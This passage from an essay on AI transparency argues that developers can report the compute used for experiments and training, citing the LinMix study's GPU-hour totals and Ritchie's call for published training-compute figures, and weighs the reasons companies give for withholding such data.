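Reporting the compute used for experiments needn't be difficult. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, reports that its published experiments took about 34,000 GPU-hours and the whole project about 51,000, including preliminary work and failed jobs. Its largest models took 1,700 GPU-hours each, so following DeepSeek's convention would have meant reporting a thirtieth of the total. A large company would find the accounting harder, because one experiment can serve several models, but it could still publish a total for the year and list the models released in that time.

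Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, makes the simpler request that companies publish each model's training compute, which they already know and could release immediately. She contrasts their silence with public promises, such as Sam Altman's that OpenAI wants to be "extremely transparent" and Amodei's statement that the public "deserves to know what is going on". If Anthropic had published this figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, readers could have tested Amodei's argument that V3 was merely on trend.

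Besides keeping their methods from competitors, developers have some good reasons to withhold data, code and hardware inventories, or to show them only to an auditor bound to confidentiality. Publishing the training data could invite copyright claims, and a full list of chips could expose a Chinese company's suppliers to American export enforcement.

Competitive concerns are much weaker reasons to withhold totals. Rivals can learn the size of a research budget from the GPU-hours spent on experiments, but not what the experiments found. A baseline is more sensitive, because a careful comparison can show competitors which change produced the gain. A developer could avoid that by comparing only the complete old and new recipes, without separate results for each component. Competition is also a poor excuse once a company has advertised its saving, because its rivals then know the saving is possible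 and have a reason to look for it.
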